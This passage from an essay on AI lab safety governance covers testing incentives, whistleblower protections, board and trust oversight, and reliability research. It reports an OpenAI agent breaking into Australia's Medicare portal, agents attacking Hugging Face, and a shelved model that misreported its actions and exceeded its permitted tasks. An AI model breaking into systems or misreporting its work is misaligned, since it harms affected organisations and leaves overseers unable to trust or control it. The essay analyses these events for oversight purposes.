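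The public would want the lab to run the test. If releasing a flawed model also did $1 billion of harm to other people, the expected total for the lab and everyone else would be 70 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −$30 million without the test. With the test it would be $63 million, because the lab would not release the flawed model. The commitment to withhold a flawed model makes the lab safer after a bad result, but it also gives the lab a reason to avoid running the test.

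A framework can remove that reason by treating a model as dangerous unless the lab can rule the danger out, as OpenAI has sometimes done. In the example, an untested model would then be certain to cost the lab the full $250 million, so testing would be much the better choice. The lab would still have an incentive to run weak tests that are unlikely to find anything, so an auditor would have to check how hard the testers tried.

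A manager who expects trouble from a bad result can give other work priority without consciously making this calculation. But this incentive alone does not show that any lab has acted on it, and labs have also published results that delayed their own products.

### Shorter testing periods

In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT‑4o into one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the newspaper that the timing was tight but the week had been enough to complete them. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

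The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, after previously giving them months. One GPT‑4 tester said that some of that model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

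OpenAI's reply is plausible for some kinds of test. A computer can run thousands of set questions in parallel, so tests that once took weeks might now take an afternoon with no loss of quality. Automation helps less with problems that nobody has thought to test for. Finding those depends on people trying things, discussing odd results and trying something else, and the GPT‑4 tester's experience suggests that this can take months.

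Running the same tests for longer would not have revealed the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT‑4o update, because none of them measured it. To find out whether shorter testing had made OpenAI's decisions worse, an auditor could list the faults that emerged after each release and count how many of them longer testing would probably have caught.

The launch party is more troubling than the length of the tests. It gives an auditor reason to ask which test result would have postponed the launch, and whether anyone had agreed on one beforehand. It does not prove that the launch date was fixed, because companies can cancel parties.

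### How organisations treat messengers

Whether people report what they notice depends partly on what happened to the last person who did. The sociologist Ron Westrum used this to classify organisations, most fully in *A typology of organisational cultures* (2004):

- In a **pathological** organisation, leaders treat information as a source of personal power. They punish people who bring bad news, and after a failure they look for a scapegoat.
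- In a **bureaucratic** organisation, people keep to their departments and the official channels. Leaders mostly ignore messengers, and after a failure they ask who broke the rules.
- In a **generative** organisation, people care more about the mission than about rank or territory. Leaders train staff to bring bad news, and a failure leads to an inquiry into its cause.

Few organisations fit one of Westrum's types throughout. A lab's researchers might discuss mistakes freely while its lawyers insist on the official channel. The types are therefore more useful for describing how a team handled a particular warning than for labelling a whole company.

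Bell and Kozlowski recount a hospital case that shows how people learn to keep quiet. A medical student saw a member of a surgical team insert a catheter without sterile preparation. She was new and assumed that the procedure was different for children. Three days later the patient had an infection, and she described what she had seen during the ward round. One senior doctor told her that the family might have overheard, and another told her that she should have spoken up in the operating room. Both had a point, but neither praised her for raising the problem, and their responses gave her reason to say less next time.

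In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

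OpenAI withdrew the terms within days of the report. It said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from their promises. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. His signature does not prove that he knew, because a chief executive may sign a long legal document without reading every clause.

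Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

Because of terms like these, an outsider who heard no complaints from OpenAI's former staff before May 2024 could not tell whether they were content or had agreed to stay quiet. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

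The labs have a serious reason for confidentiality, because their staff know things that would be useful to a rival company, a foreign government or a terrorist, such as how to get into the systems that store a model or which safeguards fail. Keeping such secrets protects the public as well as the company, but it is much harder to justify a ban on criticism this way, since a former employee can say that a launch was rushed without revealing how the model works. The open letter accepted that trade secrets needed protection, and asked for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

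Dismissing someone who has raised concerns can also discourage others from speaking up, whatever the reason for the dismissal. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody could prove that this was retaliation. Her former colleagues cannot rule it out either, and may become more cautious about raising concerns themselves.

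Accounts like these come from people who eventually spoke up. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, is using an anonymous survey of staff at six large AI companies to try to reach those who have stayed silent. The survey covers what concerns staff could raise, what stops them and how their employers assess concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not intend to compare or rank the companies. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer, so the results would be better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how many employees face them.

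### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, and OpenAI had asked this one to research medical spending. It was an internal system without the safeguards of a public model, and it turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body.

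Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data. |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident. |
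| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email. |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the incident, nine days after the email. |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing. |

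The longest delay was in detection. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach, and noticed it only because its agents' attack on Hugging Face had prompted a review of billions of past runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. Watching agents while they work should find a breach much sooner. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now does this during training, and that it had alerted the state of New South Wales to a more recent hack within 48 hours.

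OpenAI then knew about the breach for at least 29 days before telling anyone in the Australian government. This delay is harder to defend because OpenAI could have ended it with an email. Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also said, in remarks carried by KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and looked for technical counterparts.

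OpenAI's staff already knew that an outsider could run commands on a public agency's server, and the agency could not start repairs until someone told it. Waiting was a decision failure by the definition used here, even though a company has some reason to check its facts before alarming a government and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Kwon accepted that OpenAI should have spoken much sooner, and said it would now notify the people affected even when it had incomplete information.

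His second explanation is close to structural secrecy. OpenAI's security team knew what had happened and eventually reported it, but as it would report a flaw in somebody else's software. Its email described the model's actions fairly plainly, including the files the model had read and the test file it had created. But the team sent the email as a notice about a "security vulnerability", to an inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia's staff handled it as a vulnerability notice, which helps explain why the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Both organisations followed a sensible procedure for an ordinary software flaw, but neither had a procedure for a foreign company's AI breaking into a government website.

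Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written. OpenAI could probably have kept the breach quiet, so its decision to report it counts against the idea of deliberate concealment. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Westrum distinguished between organisations that repair only the fault they have found and those that look for it everywhere, and OpenAI's later response belongs with the second group.

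### What the law protects

The Medicare case depended on a company reporting on itself. Australia's government is considering a law that would make such reports compulsory, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome one. Whistleblower laws provide another route by protecting employees who go to the authorities when their company stays silent. Such protection would not have shortened the 54 days in which nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the breach, but it could matter in a period like the 29 days that followed.

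Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but the signatories of the 2024 letter pointed out that many of the risks that worried them were not illegal. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act partly fills this gap. Since January 2026 it has protected certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company and must pass the reports to their directors at least once a quarter.

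The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A product engineer who happened to see an alarming test result would probably not be covered, although the state's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a crime. The AI law's protection is therefore poorly suited to structural secrecy, in which the person who notices a problem is often not the person whose job is to deal with it.

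A bill in the US Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors when they report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

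Even a broad law helps little if an employee cannot prove why she lost her job. California's act addresses this by dividing the burden of proof. The employee has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

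## How responsibility for risk decisions is lost

A warning can reach the right person in a lab and still change nothing, because that person may not have to answer for ignoring it. A risk decision is accountable if it passes four tests:

- A named person makes the decision.
- Someone else can stop it.
- The people involved record their reasons at the time.
- A bad decision has consequences for whoever made it.

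When a lab shares approval too widely, it can end up with no named person responsible for the decision. If the safety, legal and product teams all sign off a release, each can assume that another has judged the overall risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) avoided most of this problem by giving the final decision to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, but it had no rule for what happens if they disagree.

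Under version 3.0, the two officers approved each risk report and any resulting plans for development or release, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors could still step in, but learning of a decision afterwards weakened that power, because a launch is harder to reverse than to prevent. The board and the trust had to approve a report themselves only if it relied heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models added little to the risk from other companies' models.

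Version 3.0 also required Anthropic to explain why the benefits of its models justified the risks, and to review some internal deployments made since the last report. That review does not replace notes made on the day of the deployment.

Consequences are hard to get right, because staff will learn to hide their mistakes if a lab punishes every one. Consequences should follow a defective process, not an unlucky outcome, and they need not mean dismissal. A manager might instead lose the authority to approve the next release. Anthropic's policy promised corrective action when the company confirmed a breach. It also promised an outside review about once a year. The reviewers would check whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were right, so an executive who followed the procedures but misjudged the risk would pass.

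The tests can also conflict. Each extra person with a veto makes a reckless launch less likely, but also makes it easier for the person in charge to assume that someone else would have objected.

### OpenAI's board crisis

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its directors had a duty to pursue the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity. Investors had no vote, so the board had full formal authority over OpenAI, including the power to stop a release or replace whoever had ordered it.

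Four of OpenAI's six directors decided to dismiss Altman, and the board announced the decision on Friday 17 November. The board accused him of not being "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

Over the weekend, investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. Employees had money at stake too, because the dismissal endangered a planned sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and made clear that his colleagues could follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had supported the dismissal.

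Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

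It was still a test of stop authority, because the board gave an order that powerful people opposed. Staff and investors could not legally overrule the directors, but they didn't need to, because a board has little left to control if nearly all the company's employees are about to leave.

The directors weakened their own position by not explaining their decision. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation they could not assess. Some might have sided with the board if they had seen its evidence, although Microsoft's offer and the share sale would still have given them reasons to support him. One case is not enough to tell how much the board's silence mattered compared with these incentives. Either way, any director considering a similar step now knows that three of the four who removed him were off the board within a week.

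In March 2024, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors, and OpenAI announced a hotline for anonymous reports. Two months later it set up the Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman. Peters's *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* reported that the committee became independent of management that September, with the authority to delay a launch over safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general said the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds permitted it.

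Directors may be more willing to delay one model than to dismiss a chief executive, because it is a much smaller step, and employees may be less likely to revolt. But a committee can stop only what it knows about, and it gets most of its information from the company's staff.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to solve the same problem with a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep the five trustees free of any financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect a growing number of directors over time. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh a public mission alongside stockholders' profits.

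The forum essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questioned how secure the trust's power was. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Outsiders who do not know how large that majority must be, or who holds the shares, cannot tell whether the trust could survive a serious conflict with investors.

Anthropic had itself disclosed the provision. The 2023 legal account presented it as a failsafe that protects stockholders against the trustees. This defence has some merit, because the trustees should also be accountable for their decisions, and five trustees whom nobody could overrule would fail the second test. But the people who can overrule them are stockholders, whose financial interests the trust was supposed to balance.

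In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock market listing, which gave more detail about how the company is governed. The trust can elect and remove most of the board but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

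Even the trust's majority on the board depends on a committee's consent. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board of seven, in which the trust chooses three directors by itself and the other shareholders choose three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal. The founders are likely to control this committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that one of its members will be Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive.

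If the trust wanted to replace Dario Amodei and the three directors chosen by the other shareholders opposed it, the trust would need the vote of the seventh director, whom the founders' committee had accepted. But the founders could not assemble a majority without at least one of the trust's nominees. The trust therefore seems better able to block a decision that comes before the full board than to force one through, though many decisions about a model may never reach the board.

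The founders can also overrule the trust if the employees vote with them, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to resign to overrule their board. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it is better suited to general governance than to AI safety.

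Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on these arrangements. Its filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which is in effect an argument for having confidence in them. The founders may deserve that confidence, but the trust would add the most protection if they did not.

### When a lab can rewrite its own rules

A lab with a voluntary safety framework usually writes the rules, decides whether a model has triggered them, judges its own compliance and amends the rules when it wants to. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

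Two earlier amendments show why this matters. In 2024, after finishing a round of evaluations three days late, Anthropic extended the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had encouraged rushed tests. On 14 May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its stricter security standard. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

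Anthropic recorded both changes publicly, and either may have been sensible. But when a company changes a rule that it must itself meet, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the change is an improvement or a concession. The timing of the second change makes this especially hard.

The largest change came with version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 replaced this with a list of measures that Anthropic planned to take whatever its rivals did, and a second list of measures that the whole industry would need to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic would recommend the second list but could not promise to follow it alone.

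Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- Its tests had become too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A slower laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.
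- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The research organisation RAND had judged its highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".

Anthropic added that it could have kept the old pledge by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but decided that this would go against the policy's purpose. It also argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace.

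Version 3.0 still required Anthropic to delay development in some circumstances. If Anthropic had, or would soon have, a model that could dramatically accelerate research, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would wait until it could argue strongly that it had contained the catastrophic risk. It could stop waiting once it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had good safety measures, it would delay until its own measures matched theirs.

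Anthropic would judge all these conditions itself. In a close race with careless rivals, neither commitment would apply. An April amendment made explicit that the company could still pause whenever it thought fit, but this did not oblige it to pause.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives the policy a mixed assessment. GovAI thinks the new public risk reports and safety goals make Anthropic more transparent, though they still rely largely on the company's own account. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments a company will not keep, but worries that other labs will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without offering anything in return.

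Whether the old pledge was worth keeping depends on what effect it would have had under pressure. If Anthropic was certain to abandon it as soon as it became hard to keep, little was lost by admitting this early. But even a pledge that a company might break can be useful, because breaking it has consequences. Employees could have pointed to the text, journalists could have reported the breach and the board would have had to explain itself. Anthropic avoided most of these consequences by withdrawing the pledge before it had to decide whether to honour it for a particular model. However, the earlier policy was not absolute, since it already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

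### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, another senior researcher.

Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would integrate the work into its wider research. Leike wrote that his team sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AI that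 matches human ability.

Closing a team can remove the one manager whose job was to ask for safety resources, and whose complaint would show that the company had refused them. A company can still have good reasons to close a team. Researchers who work alongside the people building a model may have more influence than a separate group, and OpenAI defended its 2026 reorganisation in similar terms.

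The pledge was also hard to enforce. It set no yearly minimum, so OpenAI could say until 2027 that it would provide the computing power later. And because the 20% referred to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, the promised share would shrink as the total grew. If the total doubled every year (a hypothetical rate), the promised amount would be only 1.25% of it after four years. A pledge that an auditor could check would have specified an amount for each quarter, a person responsible for delivering it and someone to whom the team could appeal.

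### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

The researcher Vojtěch Kovařík argues in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* that a lab could take reckless risks even if nearly everyone who worked there were decent and opposed taking them. If he is right, the problems described in accounts like Leike's may not be due to executives who cared too little.

He first argues that a company that cared only about its finances would regard the end of the world as no worse than bankruptcy, since it loses everything either way. Suppose it has to choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market. If the company's value *V* is proportional to its market share, its expected loss is 0.1*V* from the gamble and 0.2*V* from the safe option, so it should gamble. If we also count *W*, the value of everything else in the world, the expected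 loss from the gamble is 0.1(*V* + *W*), which is less than 0.2*V* only if the rest of the world is worth less than the company.

Kovařík deliberately simplifies the choice, and no real lab knows such numbers, but the example shows that a company's finances can favour a risk that almost no employee would accept. He then suggests several ways the company might still take that risk without anyone planning it.

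Selective hiring is one way responsibility for risk decisions is lost. Suppose people's estimates of a project's risk are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, the true figure is 10%, and only those who put it below 5% take jobs at the lab. The staff's average estimate will then be 2.5%. They will sincerely believe the project is safe enough, and talking to colleagues will reinforce that belief.

This step has some support. Leogao, a commenter on the essay who writes as an OpenAI employee, calls selective hiring "very real" but attributes the selection mostly to people's own choices. According to leogao, those who worry most about human extinction refuse to join, and many who care a great deal find the work stressful and leave. Leogao also guesses that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff do not take the risk of extinction seriously. This is one person's impression, but an anonymous staff survey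 could check it.

Dissent may also seem pointless. If the company will replace anyone who objects with someone who won't, each employee may decide to comply, even though together they could stop the project. Leogao reports that OpenAI has hardly ever dismissed anyone for acting on such concerns, and that most worried people left because they felt sidelined. The result may be similar, since the objectors are gone either way.

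OpenAI's employees acted together in November 2023 and overruled their board within days. They had a popular leader, a shared financial interest and an offer of jobs elsewhere. Staff who wanted to stop a risky launch might have none of these, so the episode doesn't show that employees would act together over safety.

Kovařík also suggests that a lab might divide up information. If recognising a danger requires facts A, B and C, and three teams each know a different one, nobody will see the danger. This is close to structural secrecy, and leogao thinks it has mattered less at OpenAI so far. Teams in big companies don't talk to each other much by default, but leogao doubts that more talking would worry many more people or be enough to change what teams do.

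The evidence is stronger for decision processes that favour one view. Leogao writes that people at OpenAI get promotions and resources for work that is obviously useful to the company. Safety research therefore does better if it also improves a model's abilities or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product. Long-term safety research can lose out under such a system without anyone opposing it, if it looks less useful than the alternatives at each budget meeting.

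Another commenter suggested that employees may also accept a risky decision because they believe a more reckless company would gain if theirs failed. Some of them may be right, but people at several competing labs believe this about their own employer, and they cannot all work for the most responsible one.

Kovařík offers these mechanisms as possibilities and accepts that the overall effect inside real labs might even favour responsible behaviour. His argument undermines the common reassurance that a lab must be safe because its staff are thoughtful, but it does not show that any lab is irresponsible. An auditor could test parts of the argument by counting how many employees who voiced serious disagreement were still on the same team two years later, or by comparing a risk team's private assessments with the versions it sent to other departments.

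### The shelving of GPT‑6.1 Astra

OpenAI has also stopped a launch when its tests went badly. On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, it said it had shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in staff tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

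NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that researchers flagged the behaviour during testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but that this did not make up for its faults. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but does not identify them.

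OpenAI declined to release a more useful model, which counts against the strongest form of Kovařík's argument, that commercial interest always wins. Anthropic, by contrast, chose the more usable version of Mythos 5 despite its slightly worse scores. Without the scores for OpenAI's model, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied a stricter standard than Anthropic or faced a much larger decline in scores.

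The press reports also leave out who made the decision. If the safety team stopped a launch that senior executives wanted, the team has an effective veto. If the executives decided to wait, they showed good judgement, but the case is little evidence of what would happen if they wanted to go ahead. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny that month because of its agents' break-ins, so a cautious decision may also have been the best commercial one.

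The delay was short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT‑6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). To learn whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, an auditor would need the new model's results on the two evaluations its predecessor did badly on, and would need to know whether OpenAI set the passing score before or after seeing those results.

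## Questionnaires and inspections from high-reliability organisations

Auditors can look for decision failures before an incident happens by asking how a lab's staff work on an ordinary day and checking the answers against records. Most of the tools for this come from research on high-reliability organisations (HROs).

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying American aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and a utility company that ran a nuclear plant and an electricity grid. They and their colleagues went to sea with the carriers' crews, watched people work, interviewed them and gave them questionnaires. They described in detail how careful organisations behave. But they had picked the organisations for their good records and had no comparison group with bad ones, so they could not tell which habits prevented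 accidents and which were merely common.

### The five principles

In 1999, Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the findings into five principles. Weick and Sutcliffe brought them to a wider audience in their book *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). An auditor might recognise each principle in an AI lab by the signs below.

- Preoccupation with failure: people treat small failures and near misses as clues to larger weaknesses. As Dietterich describes it, they even take a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. In a lab, researchers would write up a model's attempt to leave its test environment even if the attempt failed.
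- Reluctance to simplify: people look for several explanations before they settle on one. A lab's incident reports would set out rival explanations for a model's behaviour and describe the experiment that ruled one of them out.
- Sensitivity to operations: someone always knows what is happening now, as opposed to what the plan says. Staff could state within minutes which models are running internally and what each can access.
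- Commitment to resilience: people practise recovering from surprises. The lab would hold unannounced drills in stopping a training run.
- Deference to expertise: in a crisis, the person who knows most about the problem decides, whatever their rank. A security engineer on night duty could cut a model off from the internet without first finding a director.

The 1999 list had a looser version of the fifth principle, under which anyone could raise an alarm and halt operations. This version demands more of a lab because it gives people with no special expertise the authority to stop work.

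### Two questionnaires

*Managing the Unexpected* contains a series of self-audits. Raymond Arnold, who helps to run the internet forum LessWrong, reproduced a summary of them in his essay *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*. Three sets of questions are general:

- How alert is the firm now? For example, do people agree on what is most likely to go wrong?
- How much does the firm discourage alertness? Do managers push people to work without the information or training they need, or to do things the same way every time?
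- Where does the firm most need to be alert? The book's answer is wherever one step quickly affects the next and the steps interact in complicated ways.

The other five sets of questions deal with one principle each. They cover whether anyone investigates a near miss and changes the procedure afterwards, what people take for granted, whether staff regularly meet colleagues from other departments, whether the firm pays for training in more than one job, and whether people defer to whoever knows an issue best. Readers rate their firm on a three-point scale, from "not at all" to "a great deal", and add up the points.

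The book advises readers to look at who agrees with whom as well as at the total score. People at different levels of an HRO tend to give similar answers, so a gap between the answers of managers and front-line staff is a warning. Arnold noticed that the book recommends many changes to an organisation's culture without reporting that any had been tried and worked. The self-audits are therefore better for starting a discussion than for certifying anything.

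Researchers have tested the Safety Organizing Scale much more thoroughly. Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The Safety Organizing Scale*, turned the five principles into nine statements for hospital nurses, paraphrased here:

| Principle | What nurses rate |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | When handing over to the next nurse, we discuss what to watch for. |
| | We take time to identify the things that must not go wrong. |
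| Reluctance to simplify | We discuss other ways of doing our everyday work. |
| Sensitivity to operations | We know what each of us is good at. |
| | We discuss our special skills, so that everyone knows whom to ask. |
| Commitment to resilience | We talk about mistakes and what they can teach us. |
| | After an error, we discuss how we could have prevented it. |
| Deference to expertise | We use colleagues' particular skills to solve problems. |
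| | In a patient crisis, we quickly pool what we know. |

Each nurse rates how far their unit does these things, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (to a very great extent). The unit's score is the average of its nurses' answers. Statistical tests showed that the nine statements measure one thing, so the scale gives one overall score. The scale cannot reliably identify which principle a unit neglects, because it has only one or two statements for each principle.

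### What the scores predicted

Vogus and Sutcliffe sent the questionnaire to 3,298 nurses in 13 Catholic hospitals in the United States and received replies from 1,685 of them (51%) in 125 units. The researchers then counted the medication errors and patient falls that staff in 94 units reported over the next six months.

Units with higher safety scores reported fewer medication errors and fewer falls. The statistical model estimates the logarithm of the expected count, and the coefficient for the safety score was −0.678 for medication errors. A unit that scored one point higher would have e^−0.678 ≈ 0.51 times as many reported errors, or about 49% fewer. For falls, the coefficient of −0.629 gives about 47% fewer. The model allowed for differences in the number of patients per nurse, the nurses' education and experience, the type of unit and the hospital's location.

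However, few units differ by a whole point. *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* (Vogus and Sutcliffe, 2007), a second analysis of 78 units from the same hospital group, found an average score of 5.08 and a standard deviation of only 0.35. A score one standard deviation higher corresponds to about 21% fewer reported errors (e^(−0.678 × 0.35) ≈ 0.79). That reduction would still be worthwhile if it reflected what happened to patients.

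The 21% gap may partly reflect what nurses chose to report. Earlier research had found that hospital reporting systems caught only 5–15% of medication errors. If a unit makes 120 errors in six months and its nurses report 10% of them, the hospital counts 12, which was the average in the second analysis. If another unit makes as many errors but its nurses report 8%, the hospital counts between nine and ten. That two-point difference in reporting would be enough to produce nearly the whole gap.

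Vogus and Sutcliffe considered whether good units simply report more errors, and argued against it. If that were so, units with many reported errors should look good in other ways, but their nurse managers rated the quality of care lower. This supports their argument, although the managers also read the error reports, so their ratings are not independent. Another result weakens the argument. With the safety score held constant, units whose nurses trusted their manager more reported more medication errors, about 22% more for each point of trust. Nurses who trust a manager may be more willing to admit mistakes.

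The second analysis also found that the link between higher scores and fewer reported errors was stronger where nurses trusted their manager, or where most patients were on care pathways, which are standard plans for treating a given condition. Good habits and written procedures seem to work better together, so a lab whose staff discuss risks well but have no fixed release procedure would probably not get the full benefit of those discussions.

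These studies compared units at one point in time, so they do not show what happens when an organisation tries to adopt the principles. Many American hospitals have tried since about 2007, and Arnold describes a report from one group whose serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. The group defined such an event as a departure from the standard of care that caused a patient more than minor or minimal temporary harm. Arnold was reluctant to believe the figure. The hospital's own staff decided which events to investigate, and comparing counts from before and after the programme cannot separate its effect from that of other changes over the nine years. In a later note he suggested using the result as a rough lower limit on how long it takes to change an organisation's culture.

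The US National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022) reviews evidence that safety culture predicts accidents and injuries. Most of it concerns personal safety, such as whether workers wear protective equipment or lose days to injury, and there is less evidence about major accidents. An AI lab's gravest risks resemble major accidents, which are too rare for a study like the one in the hospitals.

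### A survey that a quarter of the staff answered

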